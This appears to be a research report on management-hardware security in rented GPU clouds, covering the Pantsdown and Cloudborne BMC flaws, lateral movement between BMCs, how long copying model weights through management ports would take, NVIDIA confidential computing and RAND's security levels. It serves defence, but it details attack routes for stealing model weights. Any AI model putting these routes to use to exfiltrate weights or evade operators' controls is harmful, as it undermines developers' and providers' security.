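A tenant has to run code on the BMC to hide a program there or send their own traffic into the management network, and an administrator account alone doesn't normally allow that. Eclypsium points out that if someone can send updates from the host, only the signature check on new firmware stops them from running code on the BMC, and some BMCs lack a working check.

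### Pantsdown

In January 2019, engineers disclosed a way for the host to reach the BMC without using the host interface. They nicknamed it Pantsdown, and its CVE number is CVE-2019-6260. *CVE-2019-6260* (Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues, 2019) reports that two common BMC chips, ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500, contain hardware bridges that let the host read and write the BMC's memory. ASPEED included the bridges deliberately, so that developers could recover a broken BMC and so that a host could operate BMC hardware that had no firmware of its own.

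An attacker with administrator rights on the host could use the bridges to copy or replace the BMC's firmware while the BMC was running. They could also change the root password by overwriting its hash in memory, or stop the BMC's processor until someone disconnected the power. The flaw was in the chip, so it affected OpenBMC, AMI's firmware and Supermicro's.

Four of the routes are open when the chip starts, and the BMC's firmware has to close them:

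| Route | What it exposes | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge on the low-speed LPC bus | All BMC memory, from the host | One setting blocks writing but not reading. To block reading, the operator must also give up some of the host's control over serial ports and wake-up events |
| Bridge in the graphics device | All BMC memory, from the host | A setting turns it off or limits where the host can write |
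| Direct memory access engine | Potentially all of the BMC's working memory, from the host | The start-up software confines it to memory reserved for graphics. ASPEED's standard version did this on the AST2500 but not on the AST2400 |
| Serial debugging port | BMC memory, from a physical port | A setting turns it off |

One type of BMC restart reopens all of these routes until the firmware closes them again. OpenBMC's developers published a patch that each server maker had to opt into, because some products use the bridges for legitimate purposes.

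INCIBE's *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) lists a severity score of 9.8. The people who found the vulnerability assumed an attacker on an adjacent network, which gives a score of 8.8, and noted a debate about whether the connection between a host and its BMC counts as a network.

Servers with the open bridges remained in use for years. Chamorro and Weekly report in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that Cloudflare checked its Quanta servers and found the flaw in some firmware versions but not others. It installed a patch and found no sign of an attack. In his DEF CON slides from August 2026, Moore adds the newer AST2600 to the chips that ship with the bridges enabled, and says someone can later clear the BMC's protective settings. His Black Hat slides from the same month name only the two older chips, so the AST2600 finding may depend on the new methods he mentions at DEF CON.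 An operator can't tell from the chip's model number alone whether a server is safe, because the firmware determines which routes are open.

### Why virtual machines usually block these routes

The operating system in a virtual machine can access only the devices the hypervisor gives it. A provider has no reason to include the host interface or the BMC's bridges, so a tenant would have to break out of the virtual machine to reach them. Eclypsium considers this harder than changing firmware on a bare-metal server, but it could also do more damage, because several customers may share the physical machine.

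Containers are a weaker barrier than virtual machines. In tests of GPU clouds in 2026, Nanos and colleagues used a flaw in NVIDIA's container software to escape from containers at multiple providers and gain root access to the surrounding virtual machines. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machines. If a provider ran the same containers directly on a physical server, the escape would give a tenant root access to the host, and possibly a way to reach its BMC.

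A bare-metal tenant already administers the host, so the tenant doesn't need to escape a virtual machine. Jeffery and colleagues warned about bare-metal rentals in their disclosure, a month before Eclypsium published its findings on IBM.

### Cloudborne

Eclypsium tested SoftLayer, a hosting company that IBM bought in 2013 and later made part of IBM Cloud. It chose SoftLayer for convenience, then noticed that the company used Supermicro servers, which Eclypsium already knew had vulnerable firmware.

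Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) describes the test. The researchers picked a data centre that seemed to have few servers of one type, to improve their chances of getting the same machine twice. They rented one, recorded its serial numbers and confirmed that its BMC had the latest firmware. Then they changed one bit of a comment in a text file in the firmware image and installed the altered image. This gave them a harmless change they could recognise later. They also added a BMC account with administrator rights. Eclypsium says any customer could have modified the firmware this way without hacking skills.

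The researchers returned the server and rented others from a different user account until they got the same machine back. They then checked what had survived IBM's cleaning:

| On the BMC | After IBM's cleaning |
|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Still there |
| Added administrator account | Gone |
| Logs from the earlier rental | Still there |
| Root password | Unchanged |

IBM's process had removed the account but had not reinstalled the firmware, so a malicious customer could have left a program there to attack whoever rented the server next. A new customer could also have learned from the old logs what the previous one had been doing. Eclypsium did not install harmful firmware or attack another customer, so the test showed only that a change could persist.

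Eclypsium named the problem Cloudborne and reported it to IBM on 6 September 2018. Eclypsium says IBM acknowledged the report four days later, asked it in October to submit the report through other contact forms, and did not reply to a message in November. IBM published a statement on 25 February 2019, a day before Eclypsium published its report.

In that statement, IBM (2019) said it would reinstall factory firmware on every BMC before giving the server to another customer, even if the BMC reported that its firmware was current. IBM would also erase the BMC's logs and generate new passwords. IBM said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the problem, and argued that a BMC's limited processing power and memory made such attacks difficult. Customers had access to their BMCs as part of the service, and IBM announced no change to that access in the statement.

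IBM rated the issue as low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*. Eclypsium scored it at 9.3, assuming the attacker needs no special privileges. If administrator rights on the host count as a high privilege, the same formula gives 8.2, which is still far from low. Eclypsium's assumption is reasonable because anyone can get those rights by renting a server.

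IBM and Eclypsium also seemed to disagree about whether IBM had already solved the problem. Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium still had unauthorised access to a server on the morning of 26 February. IBM had promised to clean BMCs before servers went to new customers, so a server that had not yet been reassigned may still have had its old firmware.

### Later tests of GPU providers

Cloudborne is more than seven years old and concerned one provider. At the DEF CON conference in August 2025, the security researcher Bill Demirkapi spoke about bare-metal clouds for machine learning. According to the talk's abstract, DEF CON's *Metal-as-a-Disservice* (2025), it would cover real cases in which weaknesses in firmware, hardware and networks could let an attacker compromise several tenants. An AI-written summary of the talk adds that Demirkapi rented GPUs, took over BMCs by swapping a manufacturer's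 tool, and planted backdoors in expansion cards that survived a reinstall of the operating system. His work would then be the closest known successor to Eclypsium's test. But the summary doesn't name a provider or mention whether a changed BMC reached another tenant, so it is better treated as a lead than as a finding.

Nanos and colleagues also found that some providers had left BMC networks open, and they could see information about other tenants through them. At one provider, machines were clearly passing between tenants without a fresh installation. They don't report running the test that IBM failed, which involves altering a BMC, returning the server and renting it again, so nobody outside the providers can say how many GPU clouds would pass it.

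### From one BMC to others

A tenant who can run code on a BMC may be able to use it to attack other tenants' BMCs. Soler and Waisman demonstrated an attack from one BMC to another in 2018, using a Dell server and an HP server whose BMCs shared a management network. They had already taken over the Dell host and its BMC, the iDRAC. The iDRAC had an unusual processor and few useful programs, so they ran their attack software on the host and used the iDRAC's own remote-login program to forward the connections. They then used a flaw in the HP server's BMC, the iLO, to take it over.

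This weakens IBM's argument about the BMC's limited processing power, because the BMC needs little of it to relay traffic for an attacker who has a full server next to it.

Soler and Waisman argue that companies often undermine their own network security by connecting the BMCs of otherwise separated servers to one management network. Someone who breaks into a public web server can then move to its BMC, from there to the BMC of a private database server, and then into the database. The usual advice to keep BMCs on a separate network does not stop an attacker who enters that network from a BMC already on it. In a rented cluster, a tenant could use the same route to get from their own server to another tenant's.

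The attacker still needs a flaw in the second BMC, or its password. On a shared network, the IPMI password leak may provide the password.

An operator can stop this movement by preventing BMCs from contacting one another. IBM said in 2019 that it kept each customer's BMCs on a private network, separate from the BMCs of other customers and of servers waiting for a customer. If waiting servers shared a network with customers' servers, a compromised server could attack those customers' servers while it waited. With IBM's setup, an intruder on one of a customer's machines could still move between that customer's BMCs.

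Moore recommends giving each BMC its own VLAN where the layout allows it. A VLAN is a virtual network that the switches keep separate from others. Standard VLAN numbering allows only 4,094 networks, so an operator with more servers would have to reuse numbers in different parts of the data centre. Many switches can also block traffic between ports on the same network, which has much the same effect.

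The management software must still reach every BMC, so a compromised BMC could attack that software or record the password it uses to log in. A stolen password is much more dangerous if it opens many BMCs. NVIDIA's guides to Infra Controller conflict on whether BMCs share a password. *Key Capabilities* lists BMC credentials "per site", which suggests they do, while *What is NICo?* says Infra Controller manages them per device.

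### Keeping the tenant away from the BMC

Moore reports that bare-metal providers disable the IPMI channel between the host and the BMC. They have to do this on the BMC or in the host's firmware, where a tenant can't reverse it. Moore also recommends blocking the drivers that use the channel, and Cloudflare limits which programs on its hosts can contact the BMC. Those measures work for a company that administers its own hosts, but a bare-metal tenant could load the driver again.

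Closing the IPMI channel does not close the Pantsdown bridges or the internal bus over which the BMC communicates with network cards, power supplies and GPUs. Moore says the BMC trusts any component on this bus, and that its software can mishandle the lengths components report. A tenant who managed to install altered firmware on a network card might therefore be able to attack the BMC from there, though Moore doesn't describe anyone doing this on a rented server.

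Some providers put their own controls on a separate card, as AWS does with Nitro. NVIDIA's BlueField cards contain a small computer that can enforce the boundaries between tenants' networks, so a tenant who took over the host would still not control those boundaries. NVIDIA lists "The machine is untrustworthy" as one of the design principles for Infra Controller, which relies on these cards.

A new BlueField card doesn't protect the provider in this way. According to NVIDIA's *Installation for DPU Mode*, the card initially trusts the host, and the operator must disable an internal connection that lets the host manage it. In the stricter configuration that NVIDIA describes for bare-metal rental, the card appears to the host as an ordinary network card, and the provider manages it through the card's own BMC.

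Nanos and colleagues checked a handful of providers for the internal connection and found at least one host where it was open. A tenant there might have been able to change the firewall meant to contain them, or install software on the card that would remain after the provider reinstalled the host. Even a correctly configured BlueField separates the host only from the network, not from the server's main BMC.

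### Cleaning a server between tenants

Eclypsium advises that whenever a customer returns a server, the provider should check for modified firmware, reinstall the host's and the BMC's firmware, delete logs and change passwords. It also warns that attackers can hide code in the firmware of disks and network cards. Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the software and firmware on BlueField cards between tenants.

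Reinstalling the BMC's firmware works only if the update overwrites everything an attacker could have changed. Soler and Waisman's scheduled task, for example, survived an iDRAC update. A compromised BMC may also fake the installation, as the iLOBleed malware did. A provider can avoid this by writing to the flash chip directly, or by having a separate security chip check the result.

Infra Controller automates part of the cleaning. NVIDIA says it erases disks, GPU memory and host memory between tenants, which protects any model weights the previous tenant left behind. During a rental, it locks the host's firmware settings. It also checks signed measurements of how the host started and updates BMC firmware on healthy servers that have no tenant.

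The security of the next tenant's weights depends more on whether the BMC is clean. *Key Capabilities* mentions updates to the BMC but not a full reinstallation after every rental. An update may not remove altered firmware. The image that Eclypsium altered was already the latest version, so a program that compared only version numbers would have left it in place. This is presumably why IBM decided to reinstall the firmware even on BMCs that appeared to be up to date.

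Eclypsium also advises customers to inspect the firmware of a newly rented server and consider reinstalling it themselves. For the BMC's firmware, this requires access to the BMC, which a careful provider will have blocked. Unless the provider supplies signed attestation of that firmware, the tenant has to trust the provider that the previous customer left nothing behind.

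## Could model weights be taken through these interfaces, and what prevents it?

An attacker with administrator access to a BMC could probably copy model weights from an ordinary GPU server, but on most machines they would have to take over the host first. Control of a fabric manager alone is probably not enough. Confidential computing can keep the weights secret even from someone who controls the host, as long as the developer checks the hardware's attestation before releasing the decryption key. Confidential computing doesn't stop an operator from switching the machine off, and NVIDIA does not claim that its version withstands sophisticated physical attacks.

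### From the disk to the GPU

Weights typically start as encrypted files on a disk. The host decrypts them into its memory, and the GPUs then load them. The table shows what an attacker could reach at each stage on a server without confidential computing. "Taking over the host" includes restarting it from the attacker's disk.

| Where the weights are | Directly from the BMC | Directly from a fabric manager | After taking over the host |
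|---|---|---|---|
| On disk, encrypted | No ordinary function reads the files | Nothing | The encrypted files, and the weights if the host can get the key |
| In host memory, decrypted | Some or all of the memory on certain models | A network path, but no permission to read | The weights |
| In GPU memory | No publicly documented route | A path to the GPUs, but no permission to read | The weights |

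Disk encryption protects model weights only if the key is also protected. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, recommends that developers keep all keys in a key management system. But if that system sends the key to any server with the right login, an attacker who has altered the host's operating system can take the key when the server fetches it. NVIDIA's researchers didn't need a key when they gained access to a host through its BMC, because the disk was unencrypted.

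An attacker who controls a BMC that can read host memory, such as HPE's iLO4, may be able to take the model's encryption key instead of copying the model from memory. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and researchers have used an iLO4 to recover disk-encryption keys from a locked host. Someone with the key could steal the encrypted files from wherever they are easiest to reach, such as a backup server, and decrypt them elsewhere. RAND makes a similar point about side-channel attacks, which many experts consider too slow to leak a whole model but which could leak a key.

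GPU memory offers no extra protection from an attacker who has taken over the host. In normal operation, the host can read and write this memory over PCIe, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of personal notes on the technology.

A fabric manager is more useful for intercepting weights in transit, because whoever controls the InfiniBand routes may be able to capture unencrypted traffic. Some training methods divide the weights among many GPUs, which send each other the pieces they need at every step. Developers also copy finished models to the servers that will run them. RAND recommends against sending readable weights over unencrypted channels, but encrypting all the traffic of a training run would take extra computation.

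### How long a copy would take

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. Its weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of the BMC's port on a DGX B300, copying them takes about 2.2 hours. At 100 megabits per second, the speed of many older management switches, it takes about 22 hours.

| Size of the copy | 100 megabits/s | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s | 800 gigabits/s |
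|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (one byte per parameter) | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 TB (four bits per parameter) | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes | 5 seconds |

These times are lower bounds for a copy of that size through one port, because they assume that the cable carries nothing else and is never idle. The BMC's small processor would have to collect, encrypt and send the data. An iLO4 can access only 16 MB of host memory at a time, so it would have to move that window about 60,000 times to read a terabyte. The data would also have to leave the management network, perhaps through a slower gateway that other machines share.

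An attacker could shorten the transfer by taking less data. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only four bits per parameter, since models still perform decently at that precision, and warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in some designs. If ten servers held the same model, an attacker could take a tenth of the weights through each server's BMC. Each port would then need only 13 minutes at full speed, although the connection out of the data centre might become the bottleneck.

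An attacker who has used the BMC to take over the host has little reason to send the weights back through the BMC. One of the host's 800-gigabit network cards could send them to another machine in the cluster in about ten seconds. That machine might have a better internet connection, and the copy might not stand out because large transfers between servers are normal in a cluster.

The management network is slower but may be less closely watched. It normally carries sensor readings, logs and occasional firmware updates, so a terabyte leaving it should be easy to spot if someone is looking. An attacker who used only 1% of a gigabit port to avoid attention would need more than nine days to transfer that much.

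RAND recommends limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. To protect against most state operations, it suggests a hardware limit, such as a deliberately slow cable, that lets out no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB, which a single BMC port could send in less than seven minutes. The limit covers all network connections together, so an operator who slowed only the main internet connection would leave the others unrestricted.

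Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use. A limit is easier to justify on the management network than on the network researchers use, because administrators rarely need to send large files out through a BMC.

### How NVIDIA's confidential computing works

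CPUs supported confidential computing before GPUs did. A CPU with this feature encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system cannot read it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA introduced GPU support with the Hopper generation because AI programs were moving more of their data and computation to GPUs.

The GPU still depends on the processor for part of the protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a setup in which the tenant's software runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with the necessary features. The tenant's model reaches the GPU in these steps:

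1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and restarts it. As it starts, the GPU checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware.
2. The GPU and the driver in the virtual machine agree on a secret key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret even if someone can read all their messages.
3. The GPU produces a signed report of its firmware and settings. It signs with a key that NVIDIA builds into the chip and that no software can read.
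4. A verification service compares the GPU's report, and a similar one from the processor, with the values it expects.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the virtual machine the key to the model.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and puts them in a part of host memory that both can reach, called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them in its protected memory.

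An attacker who had taken over the host through the BMC could read only encrypted data from the bounce buffer. The attacker couldn't change that data undetected either, because every message carries a tag calculated from its contents and the secret key. The two sides also count their messages, so the GPU rejects any old message that an attacker resends.

Blackwell GPUs can avoid the bounce buffer on servers whose processor and PCIe switches can encrypt the PCIe connection. The virtual machine and GPU can then exchange data directly, which is faster.

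In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from the memory that holds the tenant's data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing* reports that the host can still access about a thousand control settings, for functions such as power and reset. Inside the GPU, the protection seems to come mainly from blocking the host's access rather than from encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting GPU memory, but in their description of the data flow, the GPU decrypts incoming data when placing it in protected memory.

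Attestation matters as much as encryption. An attacker with BMC access might install older host firmware, turn off the processor's security features or start an altered operating system. If the checks are designed correctly, the attestation reports would then no longer match the expected values, and the developer would withhold the key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the check typically happens once, when the workload starts, so it doesn't delay each answer from the model. A developer who sends the key without checking the reports gets much less protection, because the key might go to an ordinary virtual machine that the attacker can read.

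### NVLink encryption by generation

Protection for the links between GPUs varies by GPU generation. On Hopper servers, Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitch chips to one confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but NVIDIA states in its release notes that traffic over NVLink and NVSwitch is not encrypted.

NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance, according to an AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's launch announcement. When one virtual machine has all the GPUs and switches, no other tenant shares the links, and attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Someone who could physically tap the links, or run their own code on a switch, might still be able to read the traffic.

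Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic at close to full speed. NVIDIA supports this on its HGX B200 and B300 boards for up to eight GPUs, but the software arrived later than the hardware. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user found that NVLink was missing from an eight-GPU confidential virtual machine and was promised support in a later release. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working. An operator therefore needs recent software as well as a Blackwell server.

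Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption between the processor and the GPUs and among up to eight GPUs, but not across InfiniBand. Some models need more than eight GPUs. A GB200 rack has 72, and a training run can use thousands. A developer whose model spans several servers would have to protect the traffic between those servers separately.

Encryption in the newer Rubin generation may cover a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the supported platforms, and VentureBeat describes Rubin's encryption as rack-scale. For a model that needs more than eight GPUs, this would be a bigger improvement than the move from Hopper to Blackwell.

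### Where the BMC, HMC and fabric manager stand

In confidential computing, the trusted set is the hardware and software that could expose the data if it were faulty or malicious. NVIDIA designed its system to keep the BMC out of this set. Nertney and Mandakolathur call the BMC an "extremely powerful" side channel and warn that access by the wrong person could be catastrophic. They say that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block every path from the BMC that could reach a tenant's data, and that the remaining paths show only the health of the card.

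In confidential mode, the GPU also disables a hardware debugging port and turns off its performance counters, since someone could use the counters to work out what the GPU is doing.

Nertney and Mandakolathur don't mention the HMC by name, but it manages the GPUs from outside the host, so the same restrictions presumably apply to it. If so, an attacker who controlled the HMC should not be able to read weights from a GPU in confidential mode, whatever the HMC can do in normal mode. The HMC can deliver new firmware to the GPU, but the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the version appears in the attestation report. The GPU's own firmware is part of the trusted set, so a flaw in it could undo these protections.

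Whether the fabric manager has to be trusted depends on the GPU generation. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, the switches are assigned to the tenant's virtual machine, so the tenant would normally run NVIDIA Fabric Manager there too. It is then part of the trusted set, but the operator doesn't control it. On Blackwell, the links are encrypted, so an operator's fabric manager should be able to route the traffic without reading it, though it could still disconnect the GPUs.

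### What confidential computing leaves open

A hostile operator can always shut the machine down, and NVIDIA explicitly treats attacks that cut the power or disconnect the network as out of scope. The developer loses the use of the server, and perhaps some unsaved training work. These attacks don't reveal the weights, because the keys that protect the virtual machine and GPU disappear when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets.

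Physical attacks are a more serious problem, because the operator has the hardware. NVIDIA aims to protect against basic ones, such as a probe on the PCIe bus or on the connection to the processor's memory, but not against sophisticated ones. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, used a probe on the memory connection to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with a signing key could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the developer might then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights.

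Confidential computing remains a strong defence against a remote intruder on a BMC, who can't attach a probe. It is weaker against a data centre technician or a government that can seize the building. A developer could make forged attestation reports less useful by accepting reports only from processors and GPUs it has already registered, but someone with physical access to a registered machine might still be able to steal its key.

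The tenant's own software can also leak the weights, because a confidential virtual machine protects whatever runs inside it, even a program with a flaw that lets an outsider copy files. RAND says the protected environment should run only approved, audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. It also recommends creating the encryption key inside the protected environment and never letting it leave. NVIDIA describes sending the key in from outside after attestation, so an attacker could also target the service that stores the key.

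Weights are harder to contain during training than when a model is only answering questions. Researchers have to save copies of the model, change the code and inspect the model when something goes wrong, and each of these tasks creates another way for weights to leave. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability research, give users full access to the weights.

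Speed is becoming less of an objection to confidential computing. NVIDIA tested a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on an HGX B300 server, with confidential computing on and off. Across 14 combinations of text length and number of simultaneous requests, turning it on reduced the output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations reached that level. The test ran a finished model on one server, so it doesn't show how much confidential computing would slow a large training run.

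There is less evidence about how widely GPU confidential computing is used. In mid-2024, RAND considered it "nascent and not production-ready", although its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major improvement. VentureBeat cites research by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the market researcher IDC in which 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. These figures cover organisations in general, not AI developers. NVIDIA's test used a model whose weights anyone can download, so it doesn't show whether a frontier developer would trust the technology with its own weights.

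Leading labs reportedly rent bare-metal servers, whereas NVIDIA's confidential computing runs in a virtual machine. In principle, a tenant could still use it by installing its own hypervisor on a bare-metal server and running a confidential virtual machine on it. This would protect the weights from someone who entered the host through the BMC, but the provider would first have to enable the right settings in the host's firmware.

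### Which hardening measures would have stopped which flaws

Most servers still depend on conventional security. According to Moore's timeline, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published guidance on hardening BMCs in June 2023. The same month, a CISA directive gave federal agencies 14 days to take exposed management interfaces off the internet. The directive would have limited Lava's attacks on exposed BMCs but would not have protected a BMC from someone already inside the organisation's network.

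NVIDIA's researchers, after breaking into AMI's firmware, recommended isolated management networks, prompt patches and monitoring. They also told buyers to ask how manufacturers build and test BMC firmware, and to demand basic defences against memory errors. The table compares the most common measures with flaws described earlier:

| Measure | What it would have stopped | What it would not have stopped |
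|---|---|---|
| Separate management network | Attacks from the internet on MegaRAC, and Lava's password recovery | Pantsdown, which a tenant can use from the host |
| Unique passwords and no default accounts | Recovery of Supermicro's factory passwords | The MegaRAC login bypass, which needs no password |
| IPMI switched off | The IPMI 2.0 password leak, and network attacks on OpenBMC's IPMI login | Flaws in Redfish, including the MegaRAC bypass |
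| Prompt firmware updates | The MegaRAC bypass and the UFM login flaws, once fixes existed | The IPMI password leak, which has no patch |
| Logs stored on another machine | Nothing directly, though they might have revealed the altered firmware in Eclypsium's IBM test | Password guessing on the attacker's own computer |

A separate management network blocks the widest range of remote attacks, including undiscovered ones. According to Chamorro and Weekly, Cloudflare administrators can reach each management network only from within its own data centre, through an intermediate server that checks their identity. An attacker who steals a BMC password from Cloudflare therefore still has to get through that server.

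An intruder with a BMC account may be able to undo part of this separation. Moore found that on some servers, an IPMI command can move the BMC from its own network port to the one it shares with the host. Dell, Lenovo and Cisco reserve the command for administrators, but Huawei also allows operator accounts, which are one level lower, to use it. Cluster operators can limit the damage by blocking unexpected BMC traffic on the host's network as well.

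Cloudflare disables the BMC's default accounts instead of only changing their passwords. This also helps against the IPMI password leak, which an attacker can exploit only with a valid username. The company regularly changes the passwords of its remaining fixed accounts.

Switching off IPMI is the only complete remedy for the password leak. This is easy if the operator's tools already use Redfish, but an operator with older tools may have to replace them first. Operators should also check that IPMI is still off after a firmware update or factory reset.

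Firmware updates remove flaws that the other measures only make harder to reach. But they depend on the manufacturer to fix the flaws correctly, and Supermicro needed several attempts to fix its signature check. Cloudflare is moving to OpenBMC partly to build and install fixes faster, though OpenBMC has vulnerabilities too, including login flaws in September 2026.

Logging mainly helps after an attack. Cloudflare's BMCs record successful and failed logins, power changes and firmware updates. These logs could reveal an unexpected restart or a new firmware image, both common steps in an attack on the host. They reveal much less if the attacker uses a stolen administrator account during ordinary maintenance.

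### Where this fits in RAND's list of attacks

RAND's 2024 report describes 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. None is specific to BMCs or fabric managers, but an attack through them could combine several. An intruder might exploit a flaw that the operator hasn't patched, crack a password or bribe one of the provider's engineers. RAND also lists "alternative (less secure) authentication or access schemes", meaning ways into a system that get less attention than the main login. A BMC that can take over a carefully protected host fits this description.

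RAND's examples of supply-chain risks include a set of firmware vulnerabilities, reported in July 2023, that were discovered through a breach of Gigabyte. These are almost certainly the AMI flaws that Eclypsium found in the leaked source code.

Breaking into a BMC doesn't require a government's resources. RAND describes known flaws with available patches as the easiest kind to obtain, and says attackers can automate password guessing at very low cost. Using that access to get a usable copy of the weights takes more skill, particularly if the operator watches for restarts and large transfers.

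RAND also defines five security levels (SLs), each intended to stop a more capable group of attackers. The last column gives some of the measures that would affect BMCs and fabric managers:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Software updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Security updates on production systems within 21 days, including firmware |
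| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Critical updates on production systems within 7 days, dedicated machines for weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, logs that nobody can edit, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, eight independent layers |

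Many GPU providers would miss even the SL2 deadline for firmware, because most of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested patched monthly or less often. Operators that meet the deadline can also remain vulnerable if the manufacturer is late. Gigabyte's notice about the MegaRAC login bypass came 45 days after AMI's, so an operator that installed Gigabyte's fix the day it appeared could still have been vulnerable for more than six weeks after the flaw became public.

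BMCs cause the most trouble for independent layers of security. RAND counts a layer as independent only if it would hold after all the others had failed. An attacker with BMC access can sometimes get around a host password, Secure Boot and disk encryption by changing how the server starts, so these may not count as three independent layers. Confidential computing is more independent, because the GPU and processor enforce it and the developer can check it remotely.

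Renting makes the higher security levels harder to reach. RAND says no third-party service should have access to the weights at SL3. A provider whose staff can take over the host through its BMC arguably has that access, even if nobody uses it. RAND's SL4 storage requirements include at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet these requirements, although a more customised one might. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024.

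RAND's experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore more useful for setting priorities than for predicting which attacks will fail.

### Newer versions of the levels

Other groups have since developed RAND's levels into more detailed standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware purchases. An online edition of the standard (2026), updated in June, has 43 controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The long timetable suits management hardware because a developer can switch off IPMI in an afternoon but can't easily replace the BMC on a motherboard it has already bought.

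RAND is also working on a standard for SL3. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, includes a talk on it and another on a security framework for AI data centres from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An SL3 standard could matter sooner than SL5 for companies that rent, because more providers could realistically meet it.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the ideas behind AI models, with 44 attack methods and five levels of its own. Limits on outgoing data help protect weights but would do little to protect these ideas, since someone can pass on an important idea in a short conversation.

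### What a tenant could ask a provider to prove

A tenant can check some of these protections itself and needs evidence from the provider for the rest. It could ask for the following:

- **Attestation of the processors, GPUs and switches.** The tenant should verify the signed reports before releasing any decryption key, using a copy of NVIDIA's root certificate that it already trusts.
- **Attestation of the BMC firmware.** The report should come from a separate security chip and include a random number chosen by the tenant, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
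- **A test of the management network.** The tenant can try to reach BMCs, UFM and switches from its own servers. An outside tester could repeat the attempt from the internet and from another BMC.
- **Proof that IPMI and default accounts are off.** A scan from inside the management network can confirm this for every server.
- **Patch dates.** For each serious flaw in a BMC, HMC, switch or fabric manager, the provider could show when the fix became available and when it was installed on the tenant's machines.
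- **Limits on outgoing management traffic.** The provider could show the limit for each port and for the whole network, with records of how much data has left.

Outside reviews can cover what a tenant can't test. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, has run a programme since 2023 in which approved companies examine data-centre firmware and publish reports. In January 2026 it added security requirements for specific kinds of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. A tenant could ask whether the exact version of BMC firmware on its servers has been reviewed this way, since a report on an older version may not cover flaws introduced since.

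The European standards body ETSI has also published requirements for AI computing platforms, which prohibit remote access to root-level accounts, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. A BMC administrator can gain equivalent control of the host without logging in to its root account, so a tenant should ask whether the provider also applies the rule to BMCs.
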